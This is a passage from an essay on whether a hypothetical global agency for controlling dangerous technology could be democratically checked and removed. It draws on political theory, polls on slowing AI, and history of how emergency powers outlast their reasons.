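The critics' third premise is that people living under a worldwide authority could neither check nor remove it. Scholars have argued for decades about whether international bodies can be democratic, but mostly about weak ones such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). To see what their standards imply for a strong one, suppose an engineered germ causes a pandemic and governments respond with a treaty creating a Laboratory Agency that may close any laboratory in any country. A council of member governments, each with one vote, appoints the agency's director.

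People living under this agency would want to know who had the right to give it such power, who could reverse a wrongful closure, and who could dismiss its director or abolish it.

### Standards for a body above the state

An inspector who closes a laboratory in Peru would work for an agency that no Peruvian voted for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* calls this kind of exclusion from decisions made above the state a "democratic deficit". In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that the deficit was probably permanent. Citizens of democracies already find it very hard to control their own governments' foreign policy, so he saw little reason to expect citizens of many countries to control a joint body. Real public debate would require parties and candidates to compete for international office as they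 do for national office.

Size alone makes it difficult for the governed to authorise, check and remove a world authority. In a world parliament with 1,000 seats, each member would represent about 8 million people, roughly ten times as many as a member of the US House of Representatives. The Laboratory Agency would be even more remote, because a Peruvian who objected to a closure would have to persuade the government in Lima, whose delegate would have one vote among nearly 200 on the council that appoints the inspector's boss.

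Dahl wanted people to admit that international organizations are undemocratic and to count this as a drawback, but he did not conclude that the organizations should be abolished. Both the Laboratory Agency and the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates the world's mail, fail his test, so it cannot distinguish a harmless body from a dictatorship.

In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, Andrew Moravcsik (2004) argues that critics compare international organizations with an ideal that no country meets. Democracies leave many decisions to judges, central bankers and technical officials because voters have no time to master every subject, majorities may mistreat minorities, and small lobbies often beat large unorganized groups. Moravcsik therefore asks whether an international body is more insulated from voters than national bodies that do similar work.

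He used the European Union as his test case and found it well within the normal range. National governments, most of them answerable to voters, dominate its lawmaking and can recall their representatives at will. When he wrote, ordinary EU laws needed 70 to 100 per cent of those governments' weighted votes. The EU could tax only up to about 1.3 per cent of GDP, employed about one-fortieth as many people as the comparable part of the US federal government, and had no police or army. National officials carried out most of its rules.

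The Laboratory Agency would partly pass this test. Unelected health inspectors can close restaurants in any democracy, and closing an unsafe laboratory is similar work. Enforcement is the harder part. If the agency depends on local police to close laboratories, each government can in practice veto a closure. Strict control cannot allow that veto, but if the agency sends its own officers instead, governments lose the kind of check Moravcsik relies on. EU members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020, whereas the Laboratory Agency could hardly let a country leave and reopen its laboratories, because a germ released there would spread to everyone else.

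Moravcsik doubted that his favourable verdict would hold for other organizations. It depended on member states that were influential, democratic and competent.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane looked for a standard that international bodies could actually meet. For Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule. That means its officials are justified in making rules and attaching costs to disobedience, and other people have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of states is not enough to create this right, because many governments abuse their own people and have no legitimacy to pass on. They think global democracy is too much to ask, because there is no world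 public that regularly debates common problems. Their own standard has three parts:

1. Democracies that respect rights consent to the institution and go on consenting.
2. The institution does not persistently violate the least disputed human rights, it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would match, and its conduct fits its declared procedures and goals.
3. It gives outsiders the information they need to judge all this, and they can challenge its goals and the terms on which it is accountable.

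The Laboratory Agency could meet much of this standard. Closing a laboratory violates no basic right, though jailing its staff without trial would. The agency would fail on benefits if checking DNA orders stopped the same germs with less trouble, and on conduct if it closed laboratories in weak countries but spared those with powerful friends. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing similar favouritism at the International Monetary Fund, which relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with rich patrons.

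But they could ask for less than democracy partly because the institutions they had in mind do less than governments. Those institutions do not seek a monopoly on force, and they need states' consent for major actions. An agency with its own officers should have to meet a stricter standard.

Buchanan and Keohane also accept that an institution that falls short may still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, if doing without it would be "sufficiently grim", and if it has the means and the will to correct its faults. Almost any emergency ruler would claim to meet these conditions, so the exception is safe only if somebody other than the agency decides how grim the alternative is.

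Even an agency that met the whole standard might not satisfy Popper, because it could be useful, open to criticism and widely accepted while nobody had a workable way to dismiss the people who run it.

### Members that are not democracies

Moravcsik's argument and Buchanan and Keohane's both rely on democratic member states, but democracies are now a minority of countries. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. If all these countries sat on the Laboratory Agency's council, the democracies voting together would be three votes short of a majority.

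Weighting the votes by population would make this worse. Democracy Without Borders, reporting on the same data, puts 74 per cent of the world's people in autocracies and 26 per cent in democracies. Only 7 per cent live in liberal democracies, which combine free elections with strong courts and protected rights. These categories are blunt, since V-Dem classes India as an autocracy even though Indian voters took away the ruling party's parliamentary majority in 2024. But counting India as a democracy would raise the democratic share to only about 44 per cent.

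A democracy that restrains the agency can also weaken. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*, the United States' score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy fell by 24 per cent in a single year, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st among 179 countries. A treaty that relied on American voters and courts to restrain the agency would have become less safe that year, even if its text had stayed the same.

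The treaty could give votes only to democracies. Autocracies would then have to admit inspectors from an agency in which they had no say, and China would probably refuse, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution that answers only to democracies may also neglect the world's poorest people, because democracies tend to be richer than other countries. A poor country with only one good vaccine laboratory would lose a lot if the agency closed it carelessly.

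Great powers could run the agency instead, as the United States and China would under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty. Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, argues that good regulation of AI requires the reach to enforce rules, technological power and a real commitment to rights. He thinks China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two of these. China has reach and technology, but its data protection laws give way whenever the Communist Party sees a threat to security or stability. He writes, "Governance reach without rights commitment produces enforced repression." A joint American and Chinese agency would have plenty of reach and technology, but a scientist in Shanghai would have to rely on Party-controlled courts for protection against abuse.

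### Secret reasons and expert estimates

Buchanan and Keohane treat persistent secrecy as evidence against an institution. If a car dealer won't let a mechanic inspect a car, the buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong with it. But the Laboratory Agency might have a good reason for secrecy, since explaining exactly why it closed a laboratory could teach somebody else to make the germ.

The agency could usually publish its reason for a ban and keep the recipe secret. The public knows why governments guard plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb with it. Bostrom's easy bomb is an exception, because explaining the ban would give the secret away. In that case, the agency could show the evidence to judges and legislators with security clearance, and publish it years later. The British government already uses secret evidence in some court cases. A lawyer called a special advocate sees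 the evidence on behalf of the person it concerns, but usually may not discuss the case with that person afterwards. Under a similar rule, the scientist best able to spot a mistake in the agency's evidence might never learn what it was, and voters would have to trust the few people who had seen it.

Openness would not settle how dangerous a laboratory is. Suppose the rule is to close any laboratory whose chance of starting a pandemic is more than one in a million per year. One respected expert puts a laboratory's annual chance at one in 100,000, and another at one in ten million. Experience is unlikely to show who is right, because even the more worried expert expects that laboratory to cause only one pandemic every 100,000 years on average. Whoever chooses the expert therefore decides whether the laboratory closes.

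Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on catastrophic risk at Oxford and Cambridge, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the most influential approach to existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential) rests on moral views that most of humanity does not share. They think it mixes the question of how likely extinction is with the question of what kind of future would be best, and ignores much of what other fields know about assessing risk. They also think it encourages dangerous remedies, including the surveillance in Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and that governments could misuse it to justify exceptional powers.

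Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the ethics from the study of how catastrophes happen, bring in people with different backgrounds and values, and give the public a say in policy recommendations. They argue this partly on grounds of fairness, since everyone would have to live with the measures, and partly on grounds of accuracy, since a small, like-minded group may share the same blind spots.

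The case for letting citizens decide is stronger for values and remedies than for probabilities. A random group of citizens is unlikely to estimate the chance of a laboratory leak better than a virologist, but it can decide whether a one-in-a-million risk is worth taking for a new vaccine. A virologist's training gives no special authority on that question. Experts also make value judgments when they define the danger, as Bostrom did when he chose his threshold for devastation.

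Giving the public more influence would not always mean milder controls. In the United States, much of the public is more cautious about AI than the federal government is.

### Public support is not authorisation

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls from that year. Between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

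The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University, which surveyed 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September. It asked whether American AI companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", slow down until then, keep their current pace, or move faster. Thirty per cent chose stopping, 47 per cent slowing down, 14 per cent keeping the current pace and 5 per cent moving faster. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points.

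The lowest came from a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults about a week earlier, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. They asked what American companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and did not mention a safety evaluation. Twelve per cent wanted companies to stop, 43 per cent wanted them to slow down and 37 per cent preferred the current pace. The 22-point gap between the two totals is far too large to be chance. The pollsters' methods may explain some of it, but the wording probably matters too, because waiting for a safety check sounds more reasonable than stopping.

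These polls show public support for slower development, but that support does not authorise a world authority, or even an American one. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do without specifying who would make them do it or evaluate the safety of their systems. Someone who wants OpenAI to slow down has not agreed to let foreign inspectors into American data centres, still less to bomb a data centre abroad. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the people worldwide controls would bind. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, describes polls as giving only broad indications of how the public may judge different proposals.

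A body is authorised when people entitled to decide, acting under known rules, give it particular powers. In the United States, a treaty creating the Laboratory Agency would normally need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and Congress would probably have to pass laws to carry it out. Voters could then punish the politicians responsible, which they could not do if the agency's powers rested only on a poll.

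A control can also be authorised without having public support. A legislature can lawfully approve a control that most people dislike, and a control that had 77 per cent support when it began may have 20 per cent a decade later. Buchanan and Keohane similarly distinguish having the right to rule from merely being widely believed to have it. If a benevolent-looking ruler pointed to excellent polls, critics could accept every number and still ask how people would remove the ruler if support fell.

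### Expiry dates and narrow mandates

Without an expiry date and regular votes on renewal, the agency could survive long after the danger has passed because nobody bothers to abolish it. Buchanan and Keohane similarly suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind international institutions.

The more seriously members take the vote, the greater the chance that the control lapses while people still need it. Suppose the danger lasts 50 years, members vote every five years, and each vote has a 95 per cent chance of renewing the control. The chance that the control survives all nine votes before the danger ends is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. Supporters of strict control would find that far too low if the control covered a germ that could kill billions.

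Members could reduce this conflict by putting only the agency up for renewal. If the vote failed, the ban on dangerous experiments would remain part of national law, but the director would lose the job and governments would have to agree on a new enforcer. A director who wanted to stay could still try to sway each vote by offering poor members grants for new hospitals, or by publishing an alarming report just before the vote, since the agency would hold most of the evidence about the danger. Requiring approval from two-thirds of the members, including most of the democracies, would make this harder, as would an independent report on whether the danger still exists.

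A narrow mandate prevents an agency created for one purpose from gradually taking on others. Moravcsik thinks limits of this kind have worked fairly well in the EU. When he wrote, the EU had expanded only modestly into areas such as education, policing and welfare, and every member had to agree to any change in its founding treaty. For the Laboratory Agency, however, only an expansion of the mandate should require unanimity. If every change required it, one government friendly to the agency could stop all the others from shrinking it.

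The easiest way to get around a narrow mandate is to interpret it broadly. A director with power over "work that could start a pandemic" might decide that this includes teaching virology, then writing about it, and then criticizing the agency in ways that encourage disobedience. Each step would seem like part of the original job. Someone outside the agency must therefore have the final word on what the mandate means.

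It is also harder to keep a mandate narrow for AI than for germs. Risse points out that AI is a technology people use in every sector, including health and finance, rather than a sector of its own. An AI regulator could stay within its mandate and still affect banks, newspapers and political parties.

### Courts and whistleblowers

Courts could supply that outside interpretation and reverse closures that broke the rules. There is a precedent in the UN's blacklists, which Buchanan and Keohane cite as an example of how global rules can hurt individuals. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected terrorist financiers, and governments froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU measure against him because he had not had a proper chance to see and answer the evidence. The following year the Security Council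 created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list, and in 2012 the Council removed Kadi.

The court was outside the UN, which had made the list and depended on European authorities to freeze money in Europe. If the Security Council had run the banks itself, it could have ignored the judgment. The Laboratory Agency would likewise find it much easier to ignore a judge if its own officers controlled access to the building. Even with a court on his side, Kadi waited eleven years, and a laboratory would probably go bankrupt long before that.

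A government can also disable a court without disobeying it. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges left to hear new cases. To prevent this, the Laboratory Agency's treaty could let several independent bodies appoint judges, and let judges stay in office until their successors take over.

Judges need somebody to bring them evidence. If an official closed a laboratory as a favour to a rival company, colleagues at the agency would be the most likely to know. Whistleblower protection lets them report it without losing their jobs or going to prison. The agency could undermine this by classifying the relevant documents as hazardous, so that anyone who proved the abuse would also be committing a crime. The protection therefore has to cover reports to a court or legislative committee with the right security clearance, and the agency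 must have no say in who sits on either. Proposals for strict control often encourage people to report secret laboratories, but they also need to protect people who report the inspectors.

Outsiders can restrain officials even without proof of wrongdoing. Buchanan and Keohane point out that journalists, campaigners and scientists each hold different pieces of information, and officials cannot tell when somebody will combine them. That uncertainty gives officials a reason to behave. They lose that reason if the authority can shut down newspapers and campaign groups, so free speech has practical as well as moral value here.

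### Structured transparency and shared keys

One technological safeguard is structured transparency, which means designing a system so that each party learns the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. For example, a dog trained to smell explosives can reveal a bomb in a suitcase without revealing the owner's letters. The Laboratory Agency might use machines that compare DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences and report only the matches. Inspectors could then find a smallpox order without learning anybody's trade secrets or building files on critics.

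Whoever controls the list can still abuse this system. The same software could search for a harmless crop sequence because the company selling it had annoyed the director, and the mathematics would not prevent this. If the system scanned messages, the list might include an opposition party's slogans. So changes to the list need as much outside scrutiny as the data does.

One way to provide that scrutiny is to require several independent parties to approve each change with a shared digital key. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for sharing a key. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and five people each receive a different point elsewhere on that line. Any two of them can calculate the key, because two points determine a line. One person alone cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Using a parabola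 instead of a line raises the number of people needed to three. In practice, computers use a special kind of arithmetic to ensure that too few points reveal nothing about the key.

Requiring more keyholders to agree makes the system harder to abuse but more likely to fail in a real emergency. Suppose a power-hungry director has a 20 per cent chance of bribing or threatening any one keyholder into cooperating, and that each case is independent. The director's chance of success is 20 per cent with a single keyholder, 5.8 per cent if three of five must agree, and 0.03 per cent if all five must. If each keyholder also has an independent 20 per cent chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing in a real emergency, a system that needs three of five will fail in 5.8 per cent of emergencies, and one that needs all five will fail in 67 per cent.

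This protection depends heavily on the assumption that the keyholders are independent. If three of the five work for the same government and give in together, the director's chance of success goes back up to 20 per cent, even though the equipment looks just as secure. The draft AI treaty has a similar two-key system, in which American and Chinese inspectors must both approve larger training runs. This protects the two countries from each other, but not a third country, such as Brazil, if they act together.

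Keys also protect only the system they lock. A director with enough police could arrest the keyholders, or order engineers to build a second system without any locks. Cryptography can make it difficult to abuse power secretly, so that the director has to break the rules openly, but somebody else must then be willing and able to respond.

### Landemore's citizens' assembly

The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants ordinary people to be part of the response. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. Landemore's September 2026 essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only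 after losing faith in the others. On this view, rival states need assurance that the others will cooperate, rather than a world power to coerce them, and that assurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Inspectors whom AI companies invite in, and who apply the companies' own thresholds, would not reassure a rival government.

The comparison fits the middle case in Roussel and colleagues' model of the race, where each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, but not the case where a state would race anyway.

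Landemore proposes a three-stage plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and would draft a statement of principles within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed their conclusions into a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, which could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts.

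Parts of this already work on a smaller scale. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week, and Meta held online discussions about bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Landemore admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users may not represent humanity and the companies would control the models that summarize their answers. She cites an Economist investigation that found the values of AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with.

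A citizens' assembly guards against a small circle of executives and officials deciding for everyone. Its members serve briefly and have no political careers to protect, so lobbyists can offer them less than they can offer politicians. But a worldwide assembly would face the same problem as the Laboratory Agency's council. If organizers chose 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 740 would come from autocracies, and their governments might punish some of them for what they said.

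A powerful authority could even more easily thank the assembly and ignore it. Landemore compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for violating, though she concedes that many violate it daily. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) concluded from the first Global Assembly, on climate change, that institutions will not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure. National assemblies have the same problem. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", then rejected three immediately and weakened others. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, has sent recommendations for the next global dialogue on the subject, but governments can disregard them.

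An assembly might do more good with a narrower job. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from 2026, argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should accept, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and judging afterwards whether officials stayed within them. It says they are bad at diagnosing technical accidents, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes dangerous information. This suggests that an assembly should review the Laboratory Agency's conduct every few years. If the treaty made the agency's powers lapse unless the assembly approved, the director could no longer ignore the result, but would have a strong reason to influence who organizes the assembly and which experts it hears.

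### Who could stop the agency

A lapse of powers matters only if somebody can make the director accept it. In 2016 the critics asked what would counterbalance an agency with sole access to high technology, and a treaty clause is a weak counterweight. The Laboratory Agency would be easier to stop than such an agency because it would only close laboratories, not own all the advanced ones, so national governments would keep their own scientists, equipment and armies.

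Member states could also keep control of the Laboratory Agency's money. The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so it can cause serious trouble by withholding its contribution. If no member paid more than 5 per cent of the agency's budget, one government could not cripple it by refusing to pay, but a majority of the funders could close it down. Relying on local police for enforcement could provide a similar check. The treaty might require neighbouring countries to help enforce a laboratory's closure when one government refuses, so that blocking the agency would take a large group of states.

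Under this arrangement, a world authority could be hard for any one state to refuse and still be removable. That weakens the critics' third premise, although the arrangement would have to survive a director who tried to escape it. The agency might start charging laboratories for licences until it no longer needed members' contributions, or ask for a small permanent force to deal with emergencies. Both steps would sound sensible, but members would have to refuse them to keep the power to dismiss the agency.

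The arrangement also lets governments, rather than the people they govern, dismiss the agency. Since 74 per cent of the world's people live in autocracies, most people would have no lawful way to remove the governments that hold this power.

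## Whether temporary powers end

In September 1939 Britain issued everyone with an identity card to help with conscription, rationing and security. It kept the cards after the war ended in 1945. Thirty-nine government agencies were using the records behind them by 1950, and the police often asked motorists to show their cards. That December a driver named Clarence Willcock refused, and a court convicted him. On appeal, the Lord Chief Justice criticized the police for using a wartime law in this way. A newly elected government abolished the cards in February 1952.

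Britain was a democracy throughout, and its judges and voters helped to get rid of wartime identity cards, but this still took almost seven years after the war ended. The danger from a technology might never have such a clear end, because people would still know how to make a dangerous germ, for example. A country with proper elections and courts could therefore adopt strict controls and later be unable to lift them.

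### How powers outlast their reason

The people who run an emergency measure have jobs and budgets that depend on the danger. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave much higher estimates of the Soviet missile force than the Army and Navy did. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The Air Force's analysts may have believed their estimates, since people whose job is to look for a threat tend to find one. Other parts of the government had their own analysts and could correct the mistake, but a single world authority might have no rival analysts to correct it.

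Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government secretly collected the phone records of a large share of Americans. The public learned of this in 2013, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents about it. An official oversight board then reviewed the programme and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, but the review that helped bring this about began about twelve years late and depended on someone breaking the law.

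Officials also find new uses for emergency powers. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the 2001 attacks, lets the police search a home and tell the owner later. Of the 11,129 requests for such searches in 2013, only 51 concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs. This was legal because Congress had not limited the power to terrorism cases.

*Terrorism and democratic recession*, a law review essay, proposes that terrorist attacks could weaken a democracy through emergency powers, a larger repressive apparatus, and a populist politics that treats opposition as illegitimate. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If so, formally ending an emergency would undo little of the harm, because the larger apparatus and the populist politics would remain.

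Bryan Rooney, a political scientist, argues in *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to invite crises. He was writing about war, but a technology regulator whose powers grew with every new danger would have a similar incentive to list more inventions as dangerous.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

Rooney and his colleague Anna Lührmann tried to measure how often democracies decline under emergency rule. They used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and compared periods with a declared state of emergency to periods without one, taking account of other things that can damage a democracy, such as poverty and inequality. They judged the health of each democracy by the ratings of the V-Dem Institute's country experts. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can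 erode democracy* (2019), they reported that these ratings showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown.

Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 per cent. The size of the change suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis, although both editions found a higher risk.

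These are relative increases, so their effect depends on the starting risk. Suppose a democracy has a 2 per cent chance of starting to erode in a normal year. A 75 per cent increase during an emergency would raise this to 3.5 per cent, so erosion would still be very unlikely to start in any single year. Over ten years, the chance would be about 30 per cent with a continuous emergency and 18 per cent without one. Worldwide controls might have to last much longer than ten years.

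Lührmann and Rooney also found that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. This does not mean that 86 per cent of emergencies end that way. Governments declare emergencies all the time, and at least 137 countries had one between 1985 and 2014, as Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) found in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*

### Cause or symptom

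Emergencies might cause democratic decline, or governments that are already damaging democracy might be the ones that declare them. Lührmann and Rooney allow for both by comparing emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a seriously ill democracy and may also speed up its decay.

Turkey fits this description well. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. But his government had already tightened its control over the media and the courts, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*. Erdoğan would probably have gone on weakening his opponents without the emergency, though perhaps more slowly.

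Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. An economic crisis can also damage a democracy by itself, so some of the harm that seems to come from emergency powers may come from unemployment and political anger instead.

The most useful evidence compares different kinds of emergency. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies over domestic events that people had caused, but not with emergencies over natural disasters. If emergency powers were harmful in themselves, we would expect emergencies over earthquakes and floods to lead to decline too. But an earthquake usually calls for narrower powers and gives the government nobody to treat as an enemy.

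A disaster with a new technology could resemble either a natural disaster or an attack. A germ that escaped from a laboratory might bring people together, much as a flood does. A germ that a political or religious group released on purpose would give the government a reason to watch the group's sympathizers and anyone else it could call a sympathizer.

Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent, where opposition parties could investigate the government, and where the emergency rules were well designed. But governments sometimes ignore the rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 (13 per cent) as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber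 of parliament had to approve them, possibly because some governments skip a vote they expect to lose.

The Israel Democracy Institute compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. It chose countries where democracy had already declined, so the comparison cannot be used to estimate how often emergencies do harm, but it shows how much their outcomes can differ. From 2015 Hungary had one emergency after another, over migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine, and the government often used its emergency powers for unrelated purposes. In South Korea, President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds and parliamentary staff resisted, some of the security forces hesitated, and Yoon lost office.

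Even a severe state of emergency can end through an election, as India's did in the 1970s. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi jailed opponents, censored the press and had the constitution changed to limit the courts' power to review emergencies. After 21 months she held an election and lost, and her successors reversed the constitutional change.

Emergency powers therefore seem to do the most damage when the government holding them already wants to escape checks on its power. This would make worldwide technology controls risky, because every member state would need powers to enforce them at home. Britain or Denmark might use those powers only on laboratories, while a government like Erdoğan's could use them on journalists and cite an international treaty as its excuse.

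### What happened during Covid-19

Almost every government took emergency measures in 2020, so researchers could compare how countries behaved in the same crisis. In *Pandemic backsliding*, Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) studied 144 countries from March to December 2020. They looked for seven kinds of violation: discrimination, breaches of rights that governments may never suspend, brutal enforcement, measures without a time limit, excessive limits on parliament, official disinformation, and restrictions on the media. They scored missing time limits from 0 to 2 and the other six from 0 to 3, then divided each country's total by the maximum of 20 to get a score between 0 and 1.

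Only 14 countries had no violations. Ninety seriously restricted the media. Fifty-one had emergency measures with no end date at some point, and 43 still had them by December. Autocracies scored worse on average, but some democracies also scored badly.

Edgell and colleagues then tested whether the violations were associated with fewer reported deaths. They compared death rates in each quarter, taking into account earlier deaths, health spending, the age of the population and how democratic the country had been before the pandemic. They found no clear relationship. The p-value was 0.524, which means that if violations made no difference, chance alone would produce a link at least as strong about half the time.

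Edgell and colleagues also checked whether high death rates had driven governments to commit more violations, which could have hidden a benefit of the violations, and found little sign of this. But violations were associated with more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 and fewer in the fourth, so the overall result partly reflects opposite patterns cancelling out. Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths, perhaps because they concealed some. Edgell and colleagues rightly say that their results cannot prove that violations had no effect.

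Edgell and colleagues counted a lockdown or school closure as a violation only if it was indefinite, discriminatory, disproportionate or brutally enforced. Their evidence therefore concerns the abuses that some governments added, and does not show that strict measures were useless. By the same standard, closing a dangerous laboratory would not be a violation, but jailing a reporter for writing about the closure would be. The pandemic provides some evidence that governments can be strict without committing such abuses, though a technology that could kill billions after one mistake would put them under much more pressure.

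*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) also found that the violations tended to come early and decline over time. The number of states with no violations or only minor ones rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2020 to 83 a year later, according to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*. Courts and parliaments in many democracies forced governments to weaken their measures. Some courts struck down useful quarantine and testing rules, which would alarm someone who wanted a control with no gaps.

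Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy put off an election without agreeing on a new date.

This is encouraging, but the Covid-19 emergency powers were unusually easy to end. Lockdowns were expensive and widely hated, so voters pressed governments to lift them. Few people would notice if inspectors kept visiting data centres, and fewer still would protest.

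### Nuclear weapons and the decision to go to war

Nuclear weapons provide a much longer test because the United States has had special rules for them since the 1940s. Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, thinks these rules have been disastrous for democracy. She first set out her argument in a law review article, *War and the Social Contract*, which opens with Kant's view that the people who bear the burdens of a war should decide whether to fight it.

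Scarry thinks the US Constitution limits war in two ways. Congress has to declare it, and then ordinary people have to fight it, which gives them a chance to refuse. She thinks the right to bear arms was partly meant to spread military power among the population. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she gives examples of soldiers refusing to fight. About 250,000 deserted from the Southern side in the American Civil War, and after the First World War Winston Churchill complained that British soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia as he wished.

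Nuclear weapons remove both checks, because a president can order an attack without a vote in Congress and only a few people are needed to carry it out. Scarry calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number, and she calls the resulting form of government a thermonuclear monarchy.

Scarry counts nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to doing so. The public knew about only one of them at the time, the Cuban missile crisis, and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later. In slides for a talk, Scarry (2016) compared these secret discussions with the five wars that Congress declared, which its members debated publicly as equals before voting. The presidents talked privately with subordinates, and nobody voted.

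Scarry goes further and claims that a country cannot let one leader alone decide on nuclear war and still have a healthy democracy for everything else. She blames nuclear weapons for the general decline of Congress, which has not formally declared war since they appeared.

A New York Times review of her book, reprinted in Business Standard as *Absolute power*, objected that Congress had given up most of its war powers, not only those over nuclear weapons. The wars in Korea and Vietnam support this objection. The United States fought both with conventional weapons and huge numbers of soldiers, and Congress had plenty of time to vote. It could have insisted on declaring those wars but chose not to, and the speed of nuclear missiles cannot explain that choice.

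Speed is a good reason to let a president respond alone to missiles already in the air, but a much weaker reason to let a president strike first. *Nuclear weapons, the war powers, and the constitution* makes this distinction and argues that first use without Congress raises serious constitutional questions. According to *Bomb Control*, in Issues in Science and Technology, presidents have sometimes talked to congressional leaders about using nuclear weapons, but those leaders could not stop them. John Garamendi, a member of Congress, argues in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* that Congress has a responsibility to shape policy on acquiring and using the weapons. Congress could do this under the existing constitution because it controls federal spending.

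### Secrets from birth

Voters cannot judge nuclear policy without knowing something about it. Normally, information is public in the United States unless an official decides to classify it. Under the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons was secret unless an official decided to release it. The act allowed the death penalty for passing such information on with intent to injure the United States.

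In 1979 the magazine The Progressive tested this rule with an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training. Morland had used public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants to figure out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing a proper debate about nuclear weapons. The government asked a federal court to stop the article, and Judge Robert Warren did so in March. Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would badly damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights.

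This is the argument for strict technology control applied to a single article, and it would justify stopping almost any article that had a small chance of leading to a catastrophe. The case was also hard to contest because the government filed part of its evidence in secret. The magazine's lawyers received security clearances and could read that evidence, but the editors refused clearances, which would have restricted what they could publish, and so could not see the whole case against them.

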